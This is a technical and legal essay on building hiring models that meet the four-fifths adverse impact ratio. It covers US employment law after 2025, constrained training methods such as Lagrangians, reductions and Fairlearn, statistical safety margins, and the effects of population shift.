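Legal scholars disagree about where the analysis should start. According to Fagan, Pauline Kim argues that some ways of removing bias from a model are not discrimination and so need no special justification. Suppose a developer learns that supervisors' ratings understate the performance of Black workers, and trains the model on sales figures instead. The developer has used racial data to find an error, and nobody has gained an unearned advantage. Kim's argument is much stronger for this kind of correction than for a training constraint set at 0.80, which applies whether or not the data contain an error.

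Jason Bent treats race-aware techniques as affirmative action that employers must justify under the usual tests, but he concluded in 2020 that the law left room for some of them. The main precedents are *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), in which the Supreme Court allowed voluntary plans to correct a marked imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. Those plans had to be temporary and could not unnecessarily harm other workers. A developer who applies 0.80 to every job indefinitely would struggle to meet these conditions. Zach Harned and Hanna Wallach, who are more critical of the law itself, argue that a system with access to race data may reduce bias better than one without it, but that using such a system appears to violate Title VII, which was written for human decision-makers.

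On the other side, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral practice is intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it to change the racial balance. This would cover a training constraint and probably also a choice among finished models. But the Office relies partly on Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case about a selective Virginia high school. The school had replaced its entrance exam with neutral criteria, partly to increase diversity, and an appeals court had upheld the change. The Office also cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights decision. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, objects that *Callais* was about intentionally drawing an electoral district by race, which is very different from a neutral hiring requirement.

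Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, also disputes the claim that disparate impact law forces employers to favour some groups, because the law forbids only unjustified impact. This is a good defence of the law, but it weakens the case for training to a ratio, because if an employer can comply by showing that its model measures what the job requires, it has less need to use race to reach 0.80.

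The purpose argument seems strongest against a fixed ratio that reduces accuracy, and weakest against correcting faulty data or choosing between equally good models. Courts may set the legal limit somewhere between these cases.

### The federal position since April 2025

The federal government has moved towards the stricter view. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed all agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, including under Title VII. It also ordered reviews of pending cases, court settlements and state laws. The order does not mention trained models, and a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order.

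On 29 June 2026 the EEOC (2026) voted to withdraw its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, saying they conflicted with Title VII and later Supreme Court decisions. As the Office of Legal Counsel describes them, the guidelines let an employer examine its own practices, identify an actual or potential adverse impact and take "reasonable action" in response, which could include race-conscious measures. A developer who measured a low ratio and then imposed a constraint might have argued that this was the procedure the guidelines allowed.

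Employers that followed the guidelines in good faith also had a statutory defence if sued. According to DirectEmployers (2026), that defence no longer covers actions taken after the withdrawal. *Weber* and *Johnson* remain in force, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026), but an employer must now rely on the decisions themselves.

White or male applicants can also challenge a constraint more easily since *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not face an additional burden when they claim disparate treatment. An employer that trains to its ratios may face such a claim, while one that stops checking them may face a disparate impact claim, which private plaintiffs and states can still bring. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports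 that former agency leaders consider the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers.

No court decision discussed here involved a model trained to a ratio, and the Office of Legal Counsel cites none in its opinion, so both sides argue by analogy with exams, admissions and electoral maps. A plaintiff challenging such a model might have unusually good evidence, because the ratio constraint is written into the training code, whereas disparate treatment claims often depend on indirect evidence of motive. If the developer also kept the unconstrained model, the plaintiff's expert could run both and list everyone whose result changed.

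## Writing a ratio as a constraint

Suppose a developer has settled the legal questions and wants a hiring model with an adverse impact ratio of at least 0.80. Without a constraint, the model selects 180 of the 600 applicants in group A (30%) and 80 of the 400 in group B (20%), so the ratio is 0.67. To raise the ratio in training, the developer has to express it as a condition that software can use.

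### From one ratio to a set of conditions

Let L(θ) be the loss, the score for prediction error that training tries to reduce, for a model with parameters θ. Let r_i(θ) be the share of group i that the model selects. The constrained problem is:

minimize L(θ) subject to r_i(θ) ≥ 0.8 × r_j(θ) for every pair of groups i and j

The guideline compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, but which group has the highest rate can change during training. In the earlier example with three groups, the software might lower the Asian selection rate from 65% until the white rate became the highest, which would change the denominator of every ratio. Comparing every pair of groups avoids this problem, because if each group's rate is at least 0.8 times every other group's rate, it is also at least 0.8 times the highest rate, whichever group has it. Each pair needs two conditions, one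 in each direction, so five groups need 20.

It is easy to test a ratio in only one direction and miss a disparity in the other. In *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, Yuan and Wang (2024) tried their auditing tool on COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. They divided the share of Black defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk by the same share for other defendants. The result was 1.81, which passed because the test only required a ratio above 0.80. The reverse ratio, 0.55, would have failed. Yuan and Wang point out that the test assumes a positive result is an advantage, whereas a high risk rating is a disadvantage.

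A ratio is awkward to optimise, so the developer multiplies it out. The condition r_B / r_A ≥ 0.8 becomes:

0.8 × r_A − r_B ≤ 0

This condition is linear in the rates, meaning it only multiplies each rate by a fixed number and adds the results. In the example, the left side is 0.8 × 30% − 20%, so B's rate falls short by 4 percentage points. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) calls conditions of this form rate constraints and shows that they cover many other requirements, such as a minimum accuracy for each group or a limit on how many decisions may change when a new model replaces an old one.

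Multiplying out the ratio means that violations are measured in percentage points of selection rate, and software usually tolerates small ones. If r_B is one percentage point below 0.8 times A's selection rate, the ratio is 0.77 when A's rate is 30% but 0.30 when A's rate is 2%. An employer that selects few applicants therefore needs a much tighter tolerance. The multiplied-out conditions also allow a model that rejects everyone, since zero is at least 0.8 times zero.

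Even specialists can write down the wrong rule. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) illustrate their method with what they call a version of the 80% rule, in which at least 80% of all the people selected must come from the minority. They cite Biddle's book on adverse impact, but also a 1995 law on housing for older people, which has an unrelated 80% requirement. In the example, their condition would give 208 of the 260 places to group B. Group A's selection rate would then be only 0.17 times B's, far below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. Their method also works with the correct condition, but the mistake shows why someone who knows the rule should check the formula.

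A correct formula still omits the legal exceptions. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts physical strength, which could become useless if it had to select men and women at equal rates, a requirement called demographic parity.

### Who gains and who loses a place

The developer could reach a ratio of 0.80 in the example by selecting 16 more people from B, which raises B's rate to 24%, or 30 fewer from A, which lowers A's rate to 25%. If the employer has exactly 260 places, moving 11 of them from A to B gives rates of 28.2% for A and 22.8% for B, and a ratio of 0.81. All three models satisfy the constraint, but they have very different effects on the applicants, and which one training returns depends on the objective.

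Multiplying the condition by 6,000 converts the rates into numbers of people. To meet the condition, the model then needs 240 points. Each extra person it selects from B adds 15 points, and each person it drops from A adds 8. It can reach 240 by selecting 16 more people from B or by dropping 30 from A. It can also replace people from A with people from B, which takes 11 swaps, since 11 add 253 points and ten add only 230. Selecting someone from B adds more points because B is the smaller group and because the rule multiplies A's rate by 0.8.

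The way to meet the constraint with the fewest additional expected mistakes depends on the applicants near the cutoff. Suppose the unconstrained model selects everyone with at least a 50% chance of doing well in the job, and its objective is to minimize expected mistakes, where a mistake is selecting someone who would fail or rejecting someone who would succeed. Selecting a person with a 49% chance produces 0.51 expected mistakes and rejecting that person produces 0.49, so selecting them adds 0.02. Suppose B's next-best applicants have chances of 49%, 48%, 47% and so on, and the weakest people selected from A have chances of 51%, 52%, 53% and so on. Selecting 16 more people from B then adds 2.72 expected mistakes, dropping 30 from A adds 9.30, and replacing 11 people from A with 11 from B adds 2.64. If the number of places can vary, selecting 13 more from B and six fewer from A adds only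 2.24.

The answer changes with different applicants. If 30 of the people selected from A each have a 51% chance and B's next-best applicants each have a 30% chance, dropping all 30 adds 0.60 expected mistakes, while selecting just one more person from B adds 0.40. The search drops the 30 and selects nobody new from B.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, found both patterns in real data. On the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, their constrained models moved some men to the negative class and some women to the positive one. On data about which customers of a bank would take out a term deposit, customers under 25 or over 60 had the higher selection rate. The constrained models only lowered that rate and selected nobody new from the other group, because this reduced accuracy less. The researchers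 considered this a problem even for the bank, which wants to find subscribers.

A developer who dislikes the solution with the lowest loss can add constraints. Cotter and colleagues describe a coverage constraint, which fixes the share of people that the model selects. If that share were fixed at 26%, the model could meet the ratio only by moving places from A to B. Their "no lost benefits" constraint requires each group's rate to be at least as high as under the previous model, so the developer would have to select more people from B. The example has no solution with both constraints and a ratio of 0.80, because A would keep its 180 places and leave only 80 for B. Someone at the company therefore has to decide whether to create places or take them from A. Lowering A's rate alone helps nobody in B, and researchers have studied the harm it can do.

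### The price of 0.80

The table repeats the calculation for other required ratios to show how the losses grow. It keeps the original assumptions that chances change by one percentage point from each applicant to the next and that the number of places is not fixed.

| Required ratio | More selected from B | Fewer selected from A | Extra expected mistakes | Mistakes avoided if the requirement were 0.01 lower |
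|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 13 | 6 | 2.24 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 10 | 6.16 | 0.44 |
| 1.00 | 28 | 18 | 11.54 | 0.56 |

The last column shows how much the objective would improve if the required ratio of 0.8 were lowered slightly. It is based on the Lagrange multiplier, which is the amount by which the objective would improve if a constraint were loosened by one small unit. Here the constraint is 0.8 × r_A − r_B ≤ 0, so the multiplier measures improvement per unit of change in that difference. Multiplying it by A's selection rate gives the improvement per unit of change in the ratio. The table's figures are approximate because people can only be selected in whole numbers.

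Many training methods use the multiplier, written λ, to combine the loss and the constraint in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(θ) + λ × (0.8 × r_A − r_B)

This resembles a penalty with a fixed weight, except that the software adjusts λ during training, as it did in Ramirez and colleagues' experiment. If the most accurate model already meets the condition comfortably, λ falls to zero and the legal threshold adds no mistakes. Otherwise, the right λ makes the number of mistakes added per point about equal in both groups. In the example, adding the last person from B adds 0.26 mistakes for 15 points and dropping the last person from A adds 0.12 for 8, so both add about 0.016 mistakes per point. If changes in one group added far fewer mistakes per point, the model could reduce its mistakes by making more of its changes there.

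Under the four-fifths rule, an official who saw a ratio of 0.67 knew how far it was from 0.80, but not how much worse the employer's decisions would become if it closed the gap. The California committee that compromised on 80% in 1971 could not have known this either, because the effect differs with every job and every pool of applicants. In this example, a 70% rule would have made the decisions almost no worse, while a 90% rule would have worsened them nearly three times as much as the 80% rule.

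Both sides in a lawsuit could use the multiplier. A value near zero suggests that the employer could have reduced the disparity with almost no loss of accuracy, which would help a plaintiff who has to show that a less harmful alternative existed. A high value gives some support to a defence of business necessity. But the multiplier depends on the records that define a mistake. If supervisors underrated workers from B, some of the people the model counts as likely failures would have done well, and the true loss of accuracy is smaller. Feldman and colleagues, whose definition of the ratio many software toolkits adopted, similarly note that lower accuracy may be desirable if the accuracy came from discriminatory decisions.

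Zafar and colleagues also propose the reverse formulation, in which the developer decides how much extra loss to accept, say 5%, and the software reduces the disparity as far as it can within that limit. They consider this closer to the business necessity defence. It also avoids stopping at 0.80 when a higher ratio is achievable within that limit.

### Why software cannot simply count

Training software usually adjusts a model's parameters using the gradient, a set of slopes that show how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter. A selection rate has no useful gradient. Suppose the cutoff is a score of 50 and a small adjustment raises one B applicant's score from 48.1 to 48.3. The model still rejects that applicant, so B's selection rate stays at 20%. The rate changes only when somebody crosses the cutoff, and then it jumps by 0.25 percentage points, or one person in 400.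 Its slope is therefore zero between jumps and undefined at them, so it doesn't show which adjustments would bring more B applicants closer to selection.

Because the rate is a step function, some researchers change the data or replace the rate with a smoother function, while others keep the real count but use it only where they don't need a gradient.

### Changing the data or the measure

Feldman and colleagues change the data before training. For each feature, such as a test score, they rank people within their own group. They then replace each person's value with the median of all the groups' values at that rank. In their invented example, women's scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both scores become 625.

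After a full repair, the feature has the same distribution in every group. A model that used only this feature to fill 260 places would select about 26% of each group, or 156 people from A and 104 from B. The ratio of the selection rates would be about 1, well above 0.80, so the developer may prefer a partial repair, which moves each value only part of the way toward its fully repaired value. No formula gives the right fraction, so the developer has to try several and measure the ratio each time.

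The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as 100% minus the average of the error rates for the two outcomes, so guessing scores 50%. On the Adult data, a full repair for gender reduced accuracy from about 74% to 72%. On 1,000 German credit records, a full repair for age reduced it from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. Some partial repairs also pushed the ratio above 1, putting the group that had been behind ahead, and the researchers considered this unfair to the majority. In hiring, the employer must know each new applicant's group to repair the application, and adjusting scores by rank within a racial group closely resembles the race norming that Congress banned in 1991.

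Zafar and colleagues leave the data alone and constrain a smooth stand-in for the ratio. They use the covariance between a person's group and that person's distance from the cutoff, and they keep it within a limit c:

−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (z_i − z̄) × d_i ≤ c

Here N is the number of people, z_i is 1 for someone in group A and 0 for someone in group B, z̄ is the average of z_i, and d_i is how far the person's score is above or below the cutoff. With 600 people in A and 400 in B, the expression in the middle equals 0.24 times the difference between the two groups' average distances. The constraint therefore limits the gap in average scores, which changes smoothly with the parameters. For simple models such as logistic regression, the problem is convex, so the software can reliably find the best solution.

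But a model could narrow the gap in average scores without changing the selection rates, by raising the scores of B's weakest applicants from very low to low and still selecting none of them. Zafar and colleagues found that a smaller c was associated with a higher ratio on their datasets, but they acknowledge that this link is only empirical. A developer who needs a ratio of 0.80 has to lower c gradually and count the selections each time.

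### Using real counts to set the price

The reduction method, from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), uses real selection rates and turns the constraint into a change in the cost of each decision. In the example, the software first trains an ordinary model, finds that B's rate is 4 points too low, and raises λ. It then trains a second model with a charge for selecting anyone from A and a credit for selecting anyone from B, in the proportion of 8 to 15 from the points system. It measures the rates again, adjusts λ and repeats. The method works with almost any learning algorithm because the algorithm only has to accept different costs for different people.

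A small change in λ can move the model's ratio from just below 0.80 to well above it, skipping the values in between. The method therefore returns a random mixture of models. Suppose one model selects 30% of A and 22% of B, which misses the condition by 2 points, and another selects 27.5% and 24%, which beats it by 2 points. If the employer picks between them with equal probability for each applicant, the expected rates are 28.75% and 23%, a ratio of exactly 0.80. Because the conditions are linear, the first model's shortfall and the second's surplus average to zero.

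A mixture is hard to defend to a rejected applicant, who might have been selected if the software had drawn the other model. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a simpler version that tries a range of values for λ and lets the developer choose a single model. It did about as well on held-out data, but with more than two or three groups there are too many combinations of values to try. In their main tests, on four datasets about income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations, most methods greatly reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The largest relative increase in errors was on the Dutch census data on occupations.

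The two-player method in Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan's paper adjusts λ during a single training run, which avoids the heavy computation of retraining a large neural network many times. One part of the software, the first player, adjusts the model's parameters using a smooth stand-in for the selection rates, because this step requires a gradient. The second player sets λ, which only requires checking whether the model meets the condition, so it can count actual decisions. λ therefore goes up if the counted ratio is 0.77, even if the stand-in meets the condition, and goes down if the counted ratio is 0.85, even if the stand-in still shows a violation.

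The researchers tested this on the Adult data with a condition on recall, the share of actual high earners that the model identifies. Recall in each of four overlapping groups (women, men, Black people and white people) had to be at least 95% of overall recall. The table gives the results on held-out data.

| Method | Error | Recall for women, relative to overall | Recall for Black people, relative to overall |
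|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Smooth stand-in for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Real counts for setting λ | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The smooth stand-in exaggerated the violation, so the model went well past the requirement and made more errors. With real counts, the model came much closer to 95% with no measurable loss of accuracy. It reached 95.0% for both groups on the training data but fell just short on new data, where chance differences between samples matter.

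The two players do not always converge. With neural networks, each change in λ can prompt a change in the model that reverses it, so training can oscillate indefinitely. Cotter and colleagues therefore also return a mixture of models, but they prove that it needs at most one more model than there are constraints. With two groups and two conditions, it needs at most three.

### Adjusting the cutoffs afterwards

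The developer could also give each group its own cutoff after training. In the pricing example, the cheapest model did this, selecting people from A with at least a 57% chance of success and people from B with at least a 37% chance. US law forbids separate cutoffs for employment tests, but elsewhere this is the simplest method because it needs no gradient and no retraining.

Agarwal and colleagues tested an algorithm that adjusts scores by group after training and found that it sometimes made more errors than their own method at a similar disparity. This is compatible with Lipton and colleagues' proof that separate cutoffs for each group are the most accurate, because the proof assumes perfect knowledge of each person's probability of the outcome. Changing the cutoffs cannot correct a model that ranks people badly within a group, but retraining might.

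### A ratio bound in Fairlearn

Most developers would use a library instead of programming this themselves. Agarwal and colleagues published their code in an early version of Fairlearn. In the current library, a developer passes `DemographicParity(ratio_bound=0.8)` and an ordinary learning algorithm to `ExponentiatedGradient`, which carries out the reduction.

With this setting, the library follows the original paper and compares each group's selection rate with the overall rate. The four-fifths rule compares it with the highest group's rate, a difference that is easy to miss. In the example, the overall rate is 26%, so a bound of 0.8 requires a rate of at least 20.8% for B. If the number of places stays at 260, moving four of them from A to B meets the bound. The selection rates are then 29.3% for A and 21% for B, and the adverse impact ratio is 0.72, which is below four-fifths. A developer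 who checks the finished model with Fairlearn's own function for measuring the ratio will notice this failure.

A bound of 0.895 would guarantee a ratio of at least 0.80 between any two groups, because 0.895 squared is slightly more than 0.80. But this bound is stricter than the rule, and with 260 places, the model would have to move 14 instead of 11.

The library can also limit the difference between rates, but a maximum difference of 0.2 is not equivalent to a minimum ratio of 80%. In the hiring example, the rates differ by only 0.1, so the original model would pass the difference limit even though its ratio, 0.67, is below 0.8. Yuan and Wang used 0.2 for several difference measures in their audit, explaining that there is generally no formal guide for choosing a limit.

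### A 2025 benchmark on neural networks

Most of these methods date from 2018 or earlier, and their authors tested them mainly on simple models. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) compared newer algorithms on US census data. One task was to predict which of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. In the data, 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of others earned that much, a ratio of 0.67, the same as in the hiring example.

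Because of the staircase problem, the researchers limited the difference between the two groups' average losses instead of constraining selection rates. The model therefore had to predict about equally well for both groups. They then measured how far the groups' selection rates lay, on average, from the midpoint between them. On held-out data, the unconstrained model had a distance of 0.098 and an error rate of 20.9%. The researchers considered two algorithms the best compromises. One reduced the distance to 0.083 with an error rate of 22.3%, and the other reduced it to 0.058 with an error rate of 24.4%.

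These gains are modest for a noticeable loss of accuracy, probably partly because the constraint applied to losses rather than selection rates. The algorithm that kept closest to the limit on losses ended with a distance of 0.103, no better than the unconstrained model. The researchers attribute its results to settings that favoured accuracy over the constraint, but that is hard to reconcile with how well it met the limit. A simpler explanation is that a model can predict equally well for two groups and still select them at very different rates.

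The benchmark supports Ramirez and colleagues' case for constraints over penalties. In a second task, with five categories of marital status in Virginia, the penalty needed preliminary tuning and the results were sensitive to its weight. Even after tuning, the penalized model eventually broke the limit for divorced people on held-out data. The constrained algorithms performed about as well overall and were easier to control.

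Kliachkin and colleagues also reviewed the mathematical guarantees behind more than a dozen algorithms. They found none that covers a neural network whose constraints are estimated from random samples of the data, as they usually are in practice. A developer who trains a neural network to a ratio of 0.80 therefore has no proof that the method will reach it, and has to count the finished model's selections to check.

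## Leaving a margin for chance and changed conditions

Training to a ratio of 0.80 tends to produce a model that only just reaches it. Suppose such a model would select 25% of group A and 20% of group B in the long run. From the next 500 applicants in each group, it would select 125 and 100 on average, but it could easily select 120 and 104, a ratio of 0.87, or 130 and 96, a ratio of 0.74. Results above and below 0.80 are about equally likely, so the model will fail the four-fifths rule about half the time even if nothing about the job or the applicants changes. In practice it may fail slightly more often, because training also fits quirks of the training data that new applicants do not share.

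### How large the margin must be

To work out a safe target, a developer needs to know how far a measured ratio typically strays from the true one. Statisticians often work with the logarithm of the ratio, because the logarithm of a fraction is a simple difference. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) gives a formula equivalent to this one for its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation:

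SE = √[ (1 − r_A) / (n_A × r_A) + (1 − r_B) / (n_B × r_B) ]

Here r_A and r_B are the selection rates, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants. About 95% of results lie above a point 1.645 standard errors below the true value. To have a 95% chance of measuring at least 0.80, the developer therefore needs a true ratio of at least

0.80 × e^(1.645 × SE)

With 500 applicants per group and rates of 25% and 24%, the standard error is √(0.75/125 + 0.76/120), or 0.111. The formula then gives a target of 0.80 × 1.20 = 0.96, the ratio of 24% to 25%. With 5,000 applicants per group, the standard error falls to 0.037 and the target to 0.85. The table keeps group A's rate at 25%.

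| Applicants in each group | True ratio to aim for | Selection rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.99 | 24.8% |
| 500 | 0.96 | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 22.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.85 | 21.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.82 | 20.4% |

The housing article recommends the logarithm mainly for samples of about 50 or fewer, and the plain ratio for larger ones. For 500 applicants, using the plain ratio would raise the target from 0.96 to about 0.98.

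For a small employer, a hard requirement of 0.80 in effect requires near parity. Below about 330 applicants per group, even parity does not reliably meet it. With 200 applicants in each group and identical true selection rates, one group's observed rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about one time in five. Favouring B would not help, because A would then fail more often.

The margin also reduces accuracy. In the earlier hiring example, with 600 applicants in A and 400 in B, a developer who wanted 95% confidence of meeting the threshold in a new pool of the same size would have to train to a ratio of about 0.955. The way to do this with the fewest expected mistakes is to select 24 more people from B and 17 fewer from A. This adds about nine expected mistakes, compared with 2.24 for a ratio of 0.80.

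For a large employer, a margin above 0.80 helps the model pass the four-fifths rule but does not protect against a lawsuit. With 5,000 applicants per group, a model with a ratio of 0.85 will probably pass, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. A court that follows *Jones v. City of Boston* could treat that gap as enough for a plaintiff's initial case.

These targets are for the model's true ratio, which the developer can only estimate from held-out data. The ratios in the held-out data and the next intake are both subject to chance, and the errors combine. If each contains 500 people per group, the held-out ratio would have to be about 1.03, with B slightly ahead, to give 95% confidence that the next intake's ratio will be at least 0.80.

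### Seldonian algorithms

Instead of calculating a margin by hand, a developer can use an algorithm that includes one. In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a family of algorithms named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from them, g measures the unwanted behaviour, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. For the four-fifths rule, g would be 0.8 × r_A − r_B.

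The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a candidate model that is accurate and likely to pass a later test. It then uses the other part to calculate a cautious upper bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The guarantee assumes that the data are a random sample of the population on which the employer will use the model. The size of the margin depends on the developer's other assumptions. With 500 people per group in the test data and a rate of 25% for A, a test that assumes the errors follow a bell curve requires a rate of just over 24% for B. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the errors, requires about 27%. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on a convenient approximation such as the bell curve.

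They tested their classification algorithms on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, using nine entrance exams to predict whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0. They set δ at 5% and ran 250 trials for each of five definitions of fairness, including one based on disparate impact. The Seldonian algorithms satisfied every definition without a significant loss of accuracy, although they returned no model until they had enough data. Fairlearn and Zafar and colleagues' method always returned a model, but each violated at least one definition. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), explains how this can happen when training uses a penalty. On a small dataset, training may find a model with no measured disparity that has a large disparity on new data.

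An algorithm may find no solution because the constraints conflict or it has too little data. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that an algorithm could satisfy the guarantee by never returning a model, so the guarantee alone does not make an algorithm useful. Returning no model is not necessarily fairer, because the employer then keeps its existing hiring procedure, which may have a lower ratio than the model that failed.

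The guarantee also covers only the long-run ratio. A model can pass the safety test with a true ratio of 0.80, and the employer will then measure less than 0.80 in about half of its intakes.

The 5% failure rate applies to one test of one candidate. If a developer tested 20 unacceptable models on separate data, and each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows experimentally how much luck can influence such a search. In each trial, the researchers drew 100 similar models, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and checked it on another. On the Adult income data, the chosen model also had the smallest gap on the second set in 30% to 73% of trials, depending on the method. On the much smaller German credit data, it did so in less than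 2% of trials, compared with about 1% for a random pick.

### Controlling an error rate

Some legal thresholds limit an error rate instead of a ratio between groups. Suppose a rule allowed a screening model to reject at most 5% of qualified applicants. A developer who adjusts the cutoff until the measured rate is exactly 5% has the same problem as one who trains to exactly 0.80. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) notes that the true rate still has a substantial chance of exceeding the limit.

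Neyman-Pearson classification keeps one kind of error below a limit α with probability at least 1 − δ, and makes the other kind as rare as it can. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes a method that works with any model that produces scores. The developer trains the model, then uses it to score a held-out group of people who should not be rejected. The algorithm ranks these scores and calculates, for each possible cutoff, the probability that its true error rate is above α. Among the cutoffs for which this probability is at most δ, it chooses the one that rejects the most people, so that the fewest unqualified applicants get through.

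This guarantee requires the held-out people to be independent draws from the population that the model will face. It does not depend on the quality of the model, though a poor model will make many more errors of the other kind. It does require a minimum number of held-out people:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With α and δ both at 5%, the developer needs at least 59 examples, and with exactly 59 the cutoff must not reject any of them. With fewer, no cutoff qualifies, so the developer must find more data, raise the error limit or accept a greater risk of exceeding it. If the law sets the limit at 5%, the developer cannot raise it.

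Conformal risk control provides a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts the high-probability guarantee of Seldonian algorithms with conformal guarantees, which hold on average. In the standard version, the developer adjusts one setting, such as a cutoff, and adds one imaginary error to the held-out count before comparing the total with the limit. The order in which the held-out and future cases arrive must not matter, and making the setting more cautious must never increase the error. The method also assumes that the most cautious setting, such as rejecting nobody, meets the limit, and uses that setting if no other qualifies.

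The table compares the methods for a 5% limit and 500 held-out people.

| Method | Errors allowed among the 500 | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 25 | about 55% |
| Conformal risk control | 24 | about 47% |
| Neyman-Pearson, δ = 5% | 16 | under 4% |

An average guarantee may suit a company that runs many models and cares about its total errors. It is of little use to a company with one model and a binding limit, because that model has almost an even chance of being over the limit. Conformal risk control is also hard to apply to the four-fifths rule, since a stricter cutoff can move the ratio of two groups' selection rates in either direction.

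### When the applicants change

All three methods assume that future applicants resemble past ones. Raghavan and Kim warn that a model may pass a test of selection rates in New York City but fail it in Atlanta or Phoenix, or in New York a few years later. Matching the new city's racial mix in the test data does not solve the problem, because applicants of the same race may differ between cities in education or work history. A useful model that passes in both cities may not exist.

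The ratio can change even if the gap between the groups' scores stays the same. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the cutoff selects 25% of A and 20% of B. In another city, applicants from both groups score half a standard deviation lower. The same cutoff now selects 12% of A and 9% of B, and the ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.75. If both groups had instead scored half a standard deviation higher, the ratio would have risen to 0.85.

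Researchers have studied such changes with US census data. *Retiring Adult* (2021), which introduced prediction tasks to replace the Adult dataset, includes experiments on shifts between places and between years. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) took income classifiers trained on 2014 data from US states and applied them to 2018 data. The change could widen the gap in selection rates and reduce accuracy at the same time, so the developer cannot assume that a loss on one will bring a gain on the other. The paper also derives limits on how much the gap can widen if the population changes by no more than a given amount.

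A developer who can predict how conditions will change can train a model for them. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian method by Giguere and colleagues for populations whose demographic proportions will change. The developer supplies the future proportions, or a range for each, and the safety test calculates its bound for those proportions instead of the current ones. If the model fails the test, the algorithm returns no model.

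Suppose half of B's applicants are over 40, and the model selects 30% of them and 10% of the younger half. B's overall rate is 20%, and with A's rate at 25% the ratio is 0.80. If the younger share could rise to 60%, B's rate would fall to 18% and the ratio to 0.72. To keep the ratio at 0.80 in that case, the developer could raise both of B's rates by two percentage points. The ratio for today's applicants would then be 0.88, before adding any margin for chance.

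Somebody has to supply the range, however. *Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing* (2022) argues that this limits the method's practical use, and offers a guarantee that does not require knowing the shift in sensitive attributes. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines a fair model as one whose predictions remain stable when the mix of protected groups changes. Suppose a model selects 25% of group A and 20% of group B. If ten more of every 100 applicants came from B and ten fewer from A, the overall selection rate would fall by half a percentage point. The smaller the gap between the groups, the smaller this effect, so limiting the effect also limits the gap. The paper's guarantees cover a range of demographic mixes without the developer having to know which one will occur. But a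 guarantee about the mix would not necessarily cover other changes in the population, such as the fall in applicants' scores within each group in the two-city example.

### Choices the law leaves open

The four-fifths rule does not include a confidence level. Courts often use 5% in significance tests, but according to the housing article, the 1978 guidelines do not specify that figure for adverse impact. In court, the 5% level protects an employer from having to answer for a gap that arose by chance. A developer who uses 5% to set a margin is instead limiting the risk of failing the rule, and could reasonably choose 1% or 20% depending on how serious a failure would be and how much accuracy would be lost. The housing article argues for weighing such consequences openly. In one of its examples, a 5% significance level makes sense only if wrongly penalising a landlord is about 8.5 times as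 bad as letting a discriminatory policy continue. A developer who does not choose a level may inherit a default, such as the 10% failure probability in the Neyman-Pearson algorithm as set out in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

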